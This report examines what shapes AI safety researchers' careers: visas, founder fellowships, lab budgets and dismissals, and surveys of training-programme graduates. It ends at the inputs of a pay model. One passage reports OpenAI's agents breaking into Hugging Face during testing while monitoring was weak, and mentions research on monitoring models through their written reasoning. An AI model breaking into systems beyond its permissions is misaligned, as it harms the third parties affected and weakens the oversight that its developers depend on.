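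In the United States, companies have to enter an annual lottery for most new H-1B visas, but universities, nonprofit research organisations and government research bodies are exempt. A safety nonprofit may qualify for the exemption if it mainly does research, but probably won't if it mainly campaigns. A researcher whose only H-1B came from an exempt nonprofit usually has to go through the lottery before joining a company, which makes that move harder.

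In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the United States. Later official guidance exempted people already in the country who were changing to an H-1B, such as recent graduates. Nonprofits had to pay it too. The charge is about two-fifths of the median Open Philanthropy grant for AI safety but only about a tenth of a mid-level OpenAI researcher's yearly pay, so it burdens a small nonprofit much more than a lab. The order was to last twelve months unless extended, so organisations hiring from abroad now need to check whether the charge still applies.

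Foreign graduates of American universities can usually work for a year after their degree without an H-1B, and science and engineering graduates can apply for two more years. The first year can include self-employment, but the extension requires an employer with a formal training plan. A researcher could therefore live on a grant for the first year but would then need a job to get the extension. People with outstanding records can apply for permanent residence without an employer, though applicants born in India or China may wait years for it. The O-1 visa, for people of extraordinary ability, requires an American employer or agent to apply on their behalf.

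Britain's Skilled Worker visa ties people to a licensed sponsor, much like the H-1B, but its Global Talent visa lets them change employers or work for themselves. To get the Global Talent visa, most researchers need an endorsement from a recognised body, or a job or grant that the scheme accepts. An established scientist who wants to leave a lab probably has a good chance, but a promising newcomer with a six-month grant from a small AI safety fund may not qualify.

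There is some evidence that visas affect where researchers work. Roach and Skrentny (2019) followed science and engineering PhDs from American universities into their first jobs in industry. Foreign graduates were about as likely as Americans to apply to start-ups and to receive offers from them, but much less likely to work at one. Lack of interest can't easily explain this, since they had applied. Start-ups may have been less able to handle the visa process, or the graduates may have thought an established company was a safer sponsor.

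Small safety nonprofits probably also have difficulty hiring researchers who need visas. They often have no immigration lawyer, and a foreign employee has to worry about losing the right to stay if funding runs out. The effect may be smaller for research nonprofits than for start-ups, because their exemption from the H-1B lottery makes them somewhat more attractive. Citizens and permanent residents don't face this problem. For other lab researchers, visa restrictions are more likely than the loss of health insurance to make independent work impossible.

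### A salaried year for founders, and a way back

Private organisations can provide some of the protection that the French government gave founders. GovAI is a nonprofit that researches AI policy and trains people to work on it. Its *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) advertises a one-year salaried job for people who want to start an organisation or project in AI governance or safety. The job typically pays £70,000 to £113,500 in London and $80,000 to $180,000 in Washington.

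GovAI's partner funders add about $150,000 to test and develop the idea. GovAI also helps founders meet funders and possible colleagues, and takes no stake in what they build. For new nonprofits, it can arrange a fiscal sponsor, an established organisation that handles payroll, accounts and legal paperwork until the new one can do it itself.

The scheme is more generous than the French one, because founders receive their salary regardless of how the project goes. It also makes a bad idea easier to abandon, because GovAI counts a deliberate decision not to launch as an acceptable result and encourages founders to change direction. Someone living on savings also has a reason to stop early, but someone who has raised money from donors for a particular plan may feel obliged to continue.

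GovAI can also limit the risk that protection attracts weak projects, because it chooses whom to protect, whereas the French government had to accept every unemployed person who qualified. But to choose well, GovAI has to recognise promising founders in advance, and if that were easy, a trial year would be less necessary. GovAI gives applicants a final decision within six weeks of the first conversation, so people with jobs can learn the outcome before they resign.

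The job gives the most financial protection to people who already earn about what it pays. A policy researcher on $120,000 might lose nothing by taking it. A mid-level OpenAI researcher on $1 million would give up at least $820,000 in a year, more than five times the seed funding. They might still want GovAI's contacts and advice, but the salary would do little to persuade them.

The $150,000 in seed funding is also modest. If an employee costs twice their salary, as is usually assumed, it covers one colleague on $75,000 for a year. A founder who needs a team of machine learning engineers will have to persuade larger donors before the twelve months are over, and if those donors decide slowly, the organisation could run out of money just as the founder's own salary ends.

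GovAI's scheme pays people while they try something, but it doesn't guarantee them a job afterwards. In Canada, the right to return seems to have been essential. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that Sweden goes further and requires employers to give workers up to six months of leave to start a business. They suggest that large technology companies could create more start-ups by offering staff long, protected leave. The same idea could work for safety research, for example if a lab let a researcher spend a year at a nonprofit or government institute and then come back.

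Sought-after researchers may already be able to return to their old lab without a formal guarantee, as three did when they went back to OpenAI from Thinking Machines in January 2026. Less prominent employees can't rely on this, and neither can people who plan to criticise the lab in public. A written right to return would help these two groups most, provided the lab couldn't withdraw it because of what they said while they were away.

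Job-protected leave to work at a nonprofit has drawbacks for both employers. A researcher who expects to return to a lab may avoid conclusions that would embarrass it, and the nonprofit may spend months training someone who then leaves. The lab would have to keep a job open and trust the researcher with its secrets while they worked elsewhere. Six months might be a reasonable compromise for testing an idea, but it is too short for most research projects, and the Canadian mothers who started businesses had about a year of leave.

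## Safety jobs inside AI companies: budgets, reassignment and dismissal

A researcher on an AI lab's safety team gets company pay and stock, and can use models that outsiders can't. But the lab decides how many people the team has, how much computing power it gets and what it works on. Several researchers have cited such decisions as a reason for leaving. There is much less evidence about people who stayed and gradually moved towards capabilities work, because labs don't publish records of who changes teams.

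### How a lab directs safety research

A lab can change a safety team's research without cancelling any of its projects. Suppose a team has ten people, four of whom normally test new models before release while the other six do long-term research. If the lab starts releasing models twice as often and adds no staff, testing takes eight people and leaves two for long-term research.

Computing budgets can have the same effect. Many safety experiments involve training or running large models, and the lab could use the same chips to improve a product. A manager can estimate what a better product would earn, but can't easily estimate the value of an experiment that may find nothing wrong.

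Promotion criteria can influence what researchers choose to do without a manager's order. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers with several tasks may neglect the ones that are hard to measure if their employer rewards the others. A training improvement can raise a test score within weeks, while a study of whether a model has hidden goals might produce nothing clear for a year. A safety researcher who wants a promotion therefore has a reason to pick projects that also make the model more capable. Frontier labs don't publish detailed promotion criteria, so it is hard to tell how strong this pressure is.

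A release deadline reportedly overrode safety staff at OpenAI. Months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned executives that it was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that slower testing would delay the models' release. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a letter by 20 House Democrats, who cited The New York Times. OpenAI later replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The older monitors might not have caught it, but the result suggests that the two employees were asking for something useful.

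A reorganisation can change a researcher's job even when their specialism stays the same. Carlini (2025) writes in *Career Update* that Google Brain, which he joined in 2018, was a dream job because he could do open research there. Google later merged Brain into DeepMind, and in March 2025 he left for Anthropic, initially for a year, to continue studying how attackers can exploit machine learning systems. He was frustrated partly by friction over publishing after the merger, according to a summary by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

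### Moving towards capabilities work in the same company

Companies can steer people away from safety work before hiring them. Career advisers have heard of companies encouraging applicants for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk to try for other roles instead.

Because safety and capabilities work overlap, a researcher can easily shift gradually from one towards the other. Josh Engels worked on Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team, where his projects included the science of post-training and stress tests of alignment, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*. Post-training can make a model safer, more useful or both. Someone in such a job could spend more of their time each year on making models useful without changing their title, their manager or how they describe their work.

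Company stock also makes reassignment easier to accept. Researchers who resign forfeit their unvested stock, but those who move to another team normally keep vesting. If the lab closes a researcher's safety project and offers them a product job, they can take it without losing their unvested stock. They may plan to stay only until they find something better, but remain in the product job two years later.

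Transfers can also help safety teams. Irpan (2024) moved to Google DeepMind's safety team after eight years on its robotics team, partly because he wanted a change. He had considered the move three years earlier. Nobody outside the labs knows whether more people transfer into safety or out of it.

### The computing power promised to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its cofounders. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

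OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had already secured, so the amount was fixed. If the company's total then doubled every year, that amount would fall from 20% of the total to 10% after one year and 2.5% after three. OpenAI could have kept its promise and still used nearly all its computing power for other things.

OpenAI seems to have given the team less computing power than it promised. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported later that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its computing budget had never come close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. These sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances, but their account matches what Leike said publicly.

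In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, thanked Leike and defended the company's overall strategy, including its early work on assessing AI systems for catastrophic risks. His point about OpenAI's wider record is fair, but it doesn't answer the complaint about chips.

Sutskever left the same week as Leike, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it. The remaining members joined other research groups. Spreading safety researchers through a company can bring them closer to the people who build its models, but it also means that no single leader has a safety budget to defend.

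Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement, described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI. He said the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what staff could publish (Fortune 2024). Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for very advanced AI, left in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. He objected to growing limits on what he could publish and thought people would take his warnings more seriously if he no longer worked in the industry (Fortune 2024).

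### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and both had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the breach independently. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

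The trouble reportedly began with an article in The Information on 1 September about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design was said to make its reasoning less visible. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their messages on the encrypted app Signal, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal. The company reportedly found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had disappearing messages switched on.

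OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it dismissed had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). A spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the researchers' work and denied retaliation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting. OpenAI did not say publicly which policy each person had broken.

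The researchers gave a different account in an open letter a week later. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking the Astra story, which they say undermined their own efforts to get companies to limit models that people can't monitor. They also gave separate explanations:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports.
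- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni said he had been working with other companies on monitoring, with the knowledge of board members and executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

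The two accounts are partly compatible. The researchers don't deny talking to outsiders or opening the email, but they deny that this broke the rules at the time. They say OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so both sides could sincerely believe they were right. OpenAI also had good reason to protect its model designs. But it has released too little evidence for outsiders to judge whether dismissal was justified, and no independent review has been published.

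Even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals could lead employees who don't know which conversations broke the rules to avoid outside evaluators altogether. Dismissal, like resignation, normally stops stock from vesting, but the employee can't choose the date, so people with large unvested grants have the most reason to be cautious. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied abandoning its safety commitments. In late October, the House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

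In April 2024, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said OpenAI told him it had fired him rather than warning him because of a memo he wrote about the company's security.

### From lab safety teams to METR

Some safety researchers chose to leave for independent work. In September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Joe Benton and Josh Engels said they were joining METR. Benton had led a safety research team at Anthropic, and Engels came from Google DeepMind. They planned to investigate incidents in which AI systems depart from people's instructions or intentions. Both told NBC News there should be more transparency about such incidents, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

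METR's salaries are close to those at the labs, so the main financial cost of such a move is probably lost stock. Benton and Engels have not said how much they gave up. Their choice shows that an independent organisation can attract experienced lab staff when it pays well and offers work on real incidents. It is weak evidence that a nonprofit paying $150,000 could do the same. Researchers had already resigned publicly from both OpenAI and Anthropic with warnings in February, as ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* describes.

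At least one researcher has left METR for OpenAI to study how soon AI systems might improve themselves. The researcher expected to do this work better inside the company, but would have turned down lab offers for many other roles. They published some of their opinions the day before starting, in case they later found them hard to express or changed their mind.

### Arguments about taking a lab job

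People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether to take these jobs. By August 2024, career advisers who specialise in such choices had run three surveys of people they considered experts, and still concluded that it depends on the role, the company and the person. The advisers thought some jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk were among the most useful available. They advised against most other jobs at frontier labs unless the applicant greatly trusted the company's leaders. Because the advisers chose whom to survey, the results can't show what experts in general believe.

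The best argument for joining an AI company is access to its newest models. OpenAI's researchers use models that are months ahead of public ones, and for every day of human labour, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for the median researcher there. Chandar and Frazier (2026) give these figures in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, even though they chose to stay at universities. A safety researcher outside the labs may be studying problems that the newest models no longer have and missing new ones.

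Labs could reduce this advantage by giving outside researchers access to their models. In September 2026 Sam Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. If OpenAI keeps that promise, some researchers will be able to study its newest models without working for it. But a company can withdraw access much more easily than a nonprofit can replace it, and Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to give evaluators less access.

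Lab jobs also teach skills that are hard to learn elsewhere, such as running experiments on very large models. A researcher can later take those skills to a nonprofit, as Benton did. The usual objection is that many people won't leave when they planned to, because their stock keeps vesting and their views change. Most colleagues at a lab believe in what the company is doing, or they would work somewhere else. In an open letter to lab employees, Yoshua Bengio (2026) admits to a similar experience as an academic, when he played down warnings about AI because he wanted to continue the work he loved. The career advisers suggest keeping friends and savings outside the company, which should make it easier to leave, though nobody has tested how well this works.

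Bengio mainly objects that safety staff may help the companies race. He thinks their work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He asks people who put safety first to leave. A safety team can also make a dangerous product easier to sell by fixing its most obvious faults. Defenders of these jobs reply that the companies will release their models anyway, and that if everyone who worries about catastrophe resigns, less worried people will decide whether a model is ready.

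Labs pay heavily for small differences in ability, which suggests that the next candidate for a capabilities job would not do it equally well. This weakens some people's argument that taking such a job does no harm because the lab would otherwise hire someone else. The same reasoning limits the case for safety jobs, since joining a lab's safety team adds little if the lab could easily find an equally good and equally worried replacement.

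Bengio concedes that lab staff have far more information and resources. He offers his nonprofit, LawZero, as an alternative, and says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He therefore has an interest in persuading researchers to move, but the money also makes his appeal more practical, because researchers are more likely to leave a lab for a job with a salary and computing power than for a short grant.

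Chandar and Frazier object for a different reason. As professors and students join the labs, society may lose people who understand AI well enough to help govern it and have no employer to protect. The best answer is that experts who never see frontier models will understand them less and less, while former lab staff can bring current knowledge to a regulator or nonprofit. But this only helps if enough of them leave and the labs let them talk about what they learned.

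The labs also differ in how freely their staff can speak. Coxon's resignation differed from earlier ones in that colleagues still at Anthropic publicly supported him, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Candidates comparing offers can learn more about this freedom from how a lab treated its last few critics than from its recruiters.

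### Can staff change a lab from inside?

Researchers can sometimes influence a whole company because the best of them are hard to replace. The Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Brockman also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

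More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a petition calling for slower frontier AI development. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 OpenAI employees among them. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies have to prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

It is hard to tell how much of the change came from staff. OpenAI said that what it saw in its own technology drove its policies. Political opposition to AI was also growing, and people close to the companies told Curi that executives had started trying to shape regulation because they expected some of it to pass anyway. The dropped donation is the clearest case of staff influence because it followed specific complaints from inside the company. But that decision was about political spending, and OpenAI would give up far more by slowing down a model.

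A former Google DeepMind employee says they sent its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a proposal that senior policy staff had not acted on by the time Google signed a contract with the Pentagon. The employee thought the contract's restrictions were far too weak, and resigned. The career advisers had warned that the chance to influence a company's culture should be a bonus, not a main reason for joining.

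A researcher's influence inside a company probably depends on how much the company would lose if they left. Generous vesting schedules help, because a star researcher who has already received most of their stock can threaten to resign without giving up much money. Most safety researchers have less influence, since their work brings in less revenue and a lab can postpone it without delaying a product. A capabilities researcher who is equally worried about safety may therefore have more power to slow a lab down, but has to keep making its models more capable to keep that power.

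## What surveys and career records say about researchers' choices

In surveys, AI researchers generally put interesting work and good colleagues ahead of salary. Most graduates of AI safety training programmes whose later jobs are known work on safety, and very few report capabilities jobs. Neither finding shows how much money influences researchers' choices, because none of these surveys isolates the effect of pay or grant length. Many people also didn't respond to the surveys, and junior researchers often took whatever job or grant they could get.

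### AI PhDs before the boom

*Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) reports a survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Between November 2019 and January 2020, the centre emailed 2,325 people who had recently earned AI doctorates at 20 leading American universities, and 254 (11%) completed the survey.

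Respondents rated how important various factors were in making a job attractive. Between 64% and 70% gave the top rating, "extremely important", to each of four factors: growth opportunities, colleagues and culture, freedom to follow their research interests, and interesting technical challenges. Salary and positive social impact each received that rating from about half.

They also chose up to five factors that had mattered most when they decided where to work after their PhD. Social impact seemed less important in that decision than when they imagined an attractive job. Perhaps people care less about doing good once they have real offers to compare, or perhaps they overstate how much they care when the job is hypothetical. Of the foreign graduates working in the United States, 61% chose salary, compared with 41% of American citizens.

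Only 34% of respondents were at least somewhat likely to consider a nonprofit job, compared with 68% for a large company. They liked the social impact and colleagues at nonprofits but disliked the pay. Low pay may have put them off, but so may unfamiliarity, since fewer than one in five had ever heard from a recruiter about a nonprofit or government job.

Someone can rate both salary and research freedom extremely important, so these ratings don't measure how much pay a person would give up for more freedom. Stern could estimate that tradeoff from biologists' job offers. Few of the respondents would have been safety researchers, and they answered before pay soared at the labs and some nonprofits. The ranking is probably more durable. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey of AI researchers about moving abroad, in which professional environment and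 opportunities also mattered most.

### What newcomers to AI safety say about money

MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, asked its alumni for the lowest stipend at which they would still have taken part. The average answer was $2,160 a month, and 35% said they would have taken part without a stipend. MATS and the organisation that paid the stipend cut it from about $6,400 a month to $4,800 for the winter of 2023–24, which saved enough to fund about 18 more participants.

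The MATS survey comes closer than any other here to measuring how much pay people would need to do safety work. But everyone who answered had already accepted the stipend, so the survey missed anyone the stipend had put off, as MATS acknowledges. The alumni also knew by then how useful the programme had been. Some explained that they had savings or a job to go back to, and MATS provided housing and food. Willingness to live cheaply for about ten weeks is weak evidence that someone would accept low pay for years.

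Participants in the winter 2023–24 group worried more about funding at the end of the programme than at the start. By the end, it was the second most common obstacle they reported to a safety career, after a thin publication record. At the start, 69% felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, but 82% felt confident by the end, so a lack of skill at writing applications doesn't explain the increased worry. Most of those who asked the Long-Term Future Fund for money to continue their research also received it (30 of 42). They may have been worrying about what would happen when that grant ran out.

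In a later MATS survey, one of the alumni said, "Working with short term grants is too stressful for me". Another, about to join Anthropic's alignment team, mainly hoped to do useful safety work there but also mentioned savings. These are only two comments, and MATS chose which ones to publish.

Older surveys are harder to interpret. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* covers one that the charity AI Safety Support ran in early 2021, in which academics were less concerned about funding than people in industry. Academics may already have had a salary, or industry staff may have had more to lose. The charity had spread the survey widely, and a former staff member estimated that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The same analysis reports that only 2 of 61 people who answered a survey for an introductory safety course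 planned to seek funding next. The others may still have needed money, since most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship, all of which usually pay.

In 2026, ARENA, a five-week London course that teaches machine learning skills for safety work, asked its 26 participants how confident they were that technical AI safety was the right career for them. Their average rating rose from 7.4 out of 10 before the course to 8.7 on the last day. Participants may be most enthusiastic on the last day, before they have compared any job offers.

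### Where graduates of training programmes go

MATS reports that 72 alumni of its first four programmes answered a career survey in 2024, a response rate of 46%. About 49% of respondents had jobs or internships in alignment or control (methods for keeping AI systems safe even if they misbehave), and 29% did alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities.

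The survey doesn't separate lab safety teams from nonprofits. MATS told a reader that people on labs' safety teams generally chose the alignment and control category, so the 49% includes people at both labs and nonprofits.

More recent figures from MATS are similarly favourable. In a notice for its summer 2026 programme, MATS reports that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have cofounded AI safety start-ups that are still active (MATS). MATS said in 2024 that it was also tracing alumni through public information, so these figures may include people who didn't answer its surveys. But the notice is meant to attract applicants, and "AI safety/security" could cover many kinds of job.

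*Where do AI safety fellows go?* draws on a broader dataset of 647 LinkedIn profiles of alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS and GovAI. About 80% of the alumni seemed to still be working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. The author, who is outside the programmes, extracted the data with AI tools, used personal judgement to decide which jobs counted as safety, and calls the results "directional".

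About 11% had gone on to another fellowship. One reader wondered how many did so mainly for the money and would have preferred a grant. The profiles don't show this, but researchers can use a second fellowship to get through a gap in funding as well as to learn more.

The table puts the 2024 survey and the LinkedIn data beside three other sets of results.

| Programme | Who was counted | Number | Main results |
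|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four programmes | Alumni who answered in 2024 | 72 | 49% in alignment or control jobs, 29% independent, 1.4% in capabilities |
| MATS, 2024 extension | Participants who answered about five months later | 18 | 33% independent, 22% in PhDs, 17% without work |
| Nine fellowships | People who listed them on LinkedIn | 647 | About 80% of alumni in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits |
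| ARENA, June 2026 | Everyone who finished | 26 | 6 with safety jobs due to start, 6 in hiring processes, 8 applying |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Past cohorts | Over 200 since early 2025 | Over 35% joined Anthropic to work on safety |

The six ARENA participants with jobs all had their offers before the course began, so those jobs are poor evidence of what the course achieved. It is too early to know what the other participants will do.

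The programmes choose people who already want to work on safety, which helps explain the low share in capabilities jobs. One of ARENA's main selection criteria is how likely applicants are to pursue safety instead of general AI development. Even if the courses had no influence, their graduates would go into safety more often than other people with the same technical skills. Because of this selection effect, the 80% figure doesn't measure what would happen if a fund paid for a random group of machine learning engineers to retrain.

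### Fellows who stay at Anthropic

Anthropic says more than 35% of past participants in its four-month fellowship joined the company to work on AI safety full time. It also says it has helped many others into safety jobs elsewhere, but gives no number. In a separate job advertisement, the company says over 40% of earlier fellows received a full-time offer. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the share at 25 to 50%, depending on the cohort.

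If 40% of fellows received offers and 35% joined, seven of every eight offers led to a job. But both figures are minimums and may cover different cohorts, so the real acceptance rate could be higher or lower. Each fellow who declined turned down a frontier lab's salary and stock. If Anthropic published how many declined and where they went, outsiders would have some direct evidence of how often researchers give up such pay for other work.

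Even if nearly all fellows accepted full-time offers, that wouldn't prove that money attracted them. The fellowship's advertisement asks for people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic", so most fellows were probably open to staying from the start. They had also worked with their future colleagues for months.

Choices between fellowships could also show how much pay matters to researchers. Anthropic's fellows get $3,850 a week, while MATS's summer 2026 programme paid $15,000 for twelve weeks, or $1,250 a week, plus housing. Some people probably apply to both, and those who get both offers have to choose between similar research at very different pay. A record of their choices would be more informative than asking them how much they value money.

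### What people planned and what happened

The best comparison of plans with outcomes comes from the four-month extension that followed MATS's winter 2023–24 programme. MATS surveyed participants when the extension ended in July 2024 (16 of 36 answered) and again about five months later (18 answered).

Almost all of the first group hoped to join an existing organisation, and a frontier lab was a common first choice. MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join a frontier lab and succeeded. One person got a technical job at a lab, but not in safety. Of the 18 who answered later, six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes and three had no work. One had cofounded a safety organisation, as planned, and two had started or continued a PhD, as they had hoped.

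Independent research was therefore often a fallback. Most of those considering it worried about its stability, and some did it while looking for a permanent job. A headcount of six independent researchers would not show that several might have preferred a salaried job. For these people, the lack of a job offer mattered more than the size of the pay gap.

Mentors had been more optimistic, judging that 23 of the 56 people they assessed in the main programme (41%) could get a job offer from a lab safety team within a year if they wanted one. The mentors may still have been right, because people who found a lab job quickly had no need for the extension, five months is shorter than the year the mentors considered, and with so few answers, one or two successes could easily be missing.

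Experienced people can find the move difficult too. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people who called it the most complicated career change they had made. They had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and policy.

Researchers may be interested in the labs for reasons other than pay. Before a career fair in early 2024, 23 MATS participants said which organisations they most wanted to meet, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI ranked highest. But 44% of that group's research was on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and labs had some of the best teams in that area. A participant who wanted to continue in interpretability could have picked a lab for its research, its pay or both.

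One person quoted in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* thinks most safety fellowships work as "internship programmes for the labs". The LinkedIn data suggest otherwise, since most fellows still in the field worked at nonprofits. But the quote and the data may refer to different groups of people. Only a third of the 647 profiles came from MATS, and several of the other fellowships train people for policy or journalism, where labs are less likely to be the obvious employer. The "internship" description fits Anthropic's own fellowship much better.

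### How missing answers change the results

People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, and some may not want the programme that trained them to know they left. An analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey, which 123 people answered, describes the sample as "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni".

In the 2024 survey, one of the 72 respondents reported a capabilities job. If those 72 were 46% of eligible alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 didn't answer. The true share working in capabilities could be quite different, depending on what those 85 were doing.

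| Share of the 85 non-respondents in capabilities jobs | Alumni in capabilities jobs, including the one who answered | Share of all 157 alumni |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.6% |
| 5% | About 5 | 3% |
| 10% | About 9 or 10 | 6% |
| 20% | 18 | 11% |

If one in ten of the alumni who didn't respond worked on capabilities, the share of all alumni doing so would be four times the reported 1.4%. Similarly, 78% of respondents did alignment work, but the share among all alumni would be 63% if only half of those who didn't respond did such work. The survey could also have undercounted alignment work, for example if people with demanding jobs on lab safety teams were too busy to reply.

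The 1.4% figure is imprecise because a few late answers could change it substantially. Two more alumni with capabilities jobs first answered in September 2024, after MATS had prepared its statistics. Including them would raise the share with capabilities jobs from 1 in 72 (1.4%) to 3 in 74 (4.1%). MATS fairly objects that adding only these two would exaggerate the share, since several other alumni also answered late.

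The survey of AI PhDs overrepresented academics. About 54% of respondents worked in universities and 38% in companies, whereas career records of a similar group put the shares at 34% and 60%. An academic was therefore about 2.5 times as likely as someone in industry to be in the sample. Aiken and colleagues suggest that academics may have been more willing to answer, and that their email addresses were easier to find. Weighting the answers could correct the balance between sectors, but not any difference between the industry researchers who replied and those who didn't.

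Like surveys, LinkedIn data depend on what people choose to disclose. The dataset has 218 MATS profiles, fewer than half of the 446 people MATS says it has trained. One reader suspected that people who left the field were less likely to list the fellowship because their new employers wouldn't recognise it. Some senior safety researchers may also have removed it to avoid unwanted messages.

### What job labels and retention figures hide

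Some of the MATS alumni who reported working on capabilities also selected alignment. Both answers may be accurate, but a survey that allowed only one would count the same work as safety or capabilities depending on which the respondent thought of first. Asking people how they had spent the past month would be more informative, although those who felt uneasy about their work might still describe it too favorably.

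Company-wide retention rates can hide large losses of safety staff. At a lab with 10,000 employees, Olson's estimate of 3.4% would mean 340 safety staff. If 100 of them resigned in protest, the safety team would shrink by 29%, but the company's retention rate would fall by only one percentage point. Employees may also stay because they have large amounts of unvested stock as much as because they are content.

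Counts of moves between labs are similarly hard to interpret without knowing what work people did before and after. They include a researcher who leaves OpenAI's safety team for Anthropic's, even though that person still does safety work, and they omit one who moves from safety to pretraining within Anthropic.

Official records, such as those used in the Census study of AI researchers, don't depend on who answers a survey, but they can't show whether someone worked on safety.

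### Where words and moves agree

Safety researchers' stated motives broadly match what they do. Most people who trained in AI safety and whose careers can be traced still work in the field, many at nonprofits, which usually pay less than labs. Some alumni also said they would have done the training without pay. Even if non-response inflated the 80% figure, the error would have to be very large for most graduates to have gone into capabilities research.

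Surveys and career records conflict most clearly for AI researchers in general. The PhDs in the 2020 survey rated universities the most attractive employers overall, but most of their contemporaries worked in companies. Higher pay in companies is one possible explanation, and the shortage of permanent university posts is another. The survey also overrepresented academics, so the preference for universities may have been weaker than it looked.

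Safety researchers face a conflict between wanting a stable job and doing independent research. This probably reflects the number of jobs more than anyone's values, though the evidence dates from 2024 and hiring may have become easier since then. A programme could test this by asking graduates about every offer they received, including those they turned down. If a graduate had only one offer, their choice is weak evidence of how they weigh pay against safety.

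A survey could isolate the effect of grant length by asking people in the field about hypothetical jobs, as Sauermann and Roach did with junior scientists, and randomly varying the salary and years of guaranteed funding. If people were equally willing to accept $150,000 a year for three years and $200,000 for one, the extra two years of security would be worth about $50,000 a year to them. Comparing their answers with the job offers they later accepted would help.

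## A calculation comparing three job offers

No one has surveyed researchers about pay and grant length together, but a simple model can show how the two combine. It compares three offers over four years: a lab job with salary and stock, a nonprofit job with salary alone, and a one-year grant that the funder may not renew. The model uses round numbers for illustration and does not estimate what real researchers would choose. With these inputs, a researcher would have to accept a pay cut of more than $600,000 a year to take the grant instead of the lab job, and making the grant more secure would reduce that cut by less than $40,000 a year.

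### The inputs

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Lab salary | $350,000 a year |
| Lab stock | $350,000 a year at the price on joining, with an even chance of halving or doubling |
| Nonprofit salary | $346,000 a year |
| Grant | $120,000 a year |
| Chance of each renewal | 70% |
| After a refusal | Six months without income, then a new grant at the same rate for the rest of the year |
| Spending during those six months | $2,000 a month, from family or borrowing |

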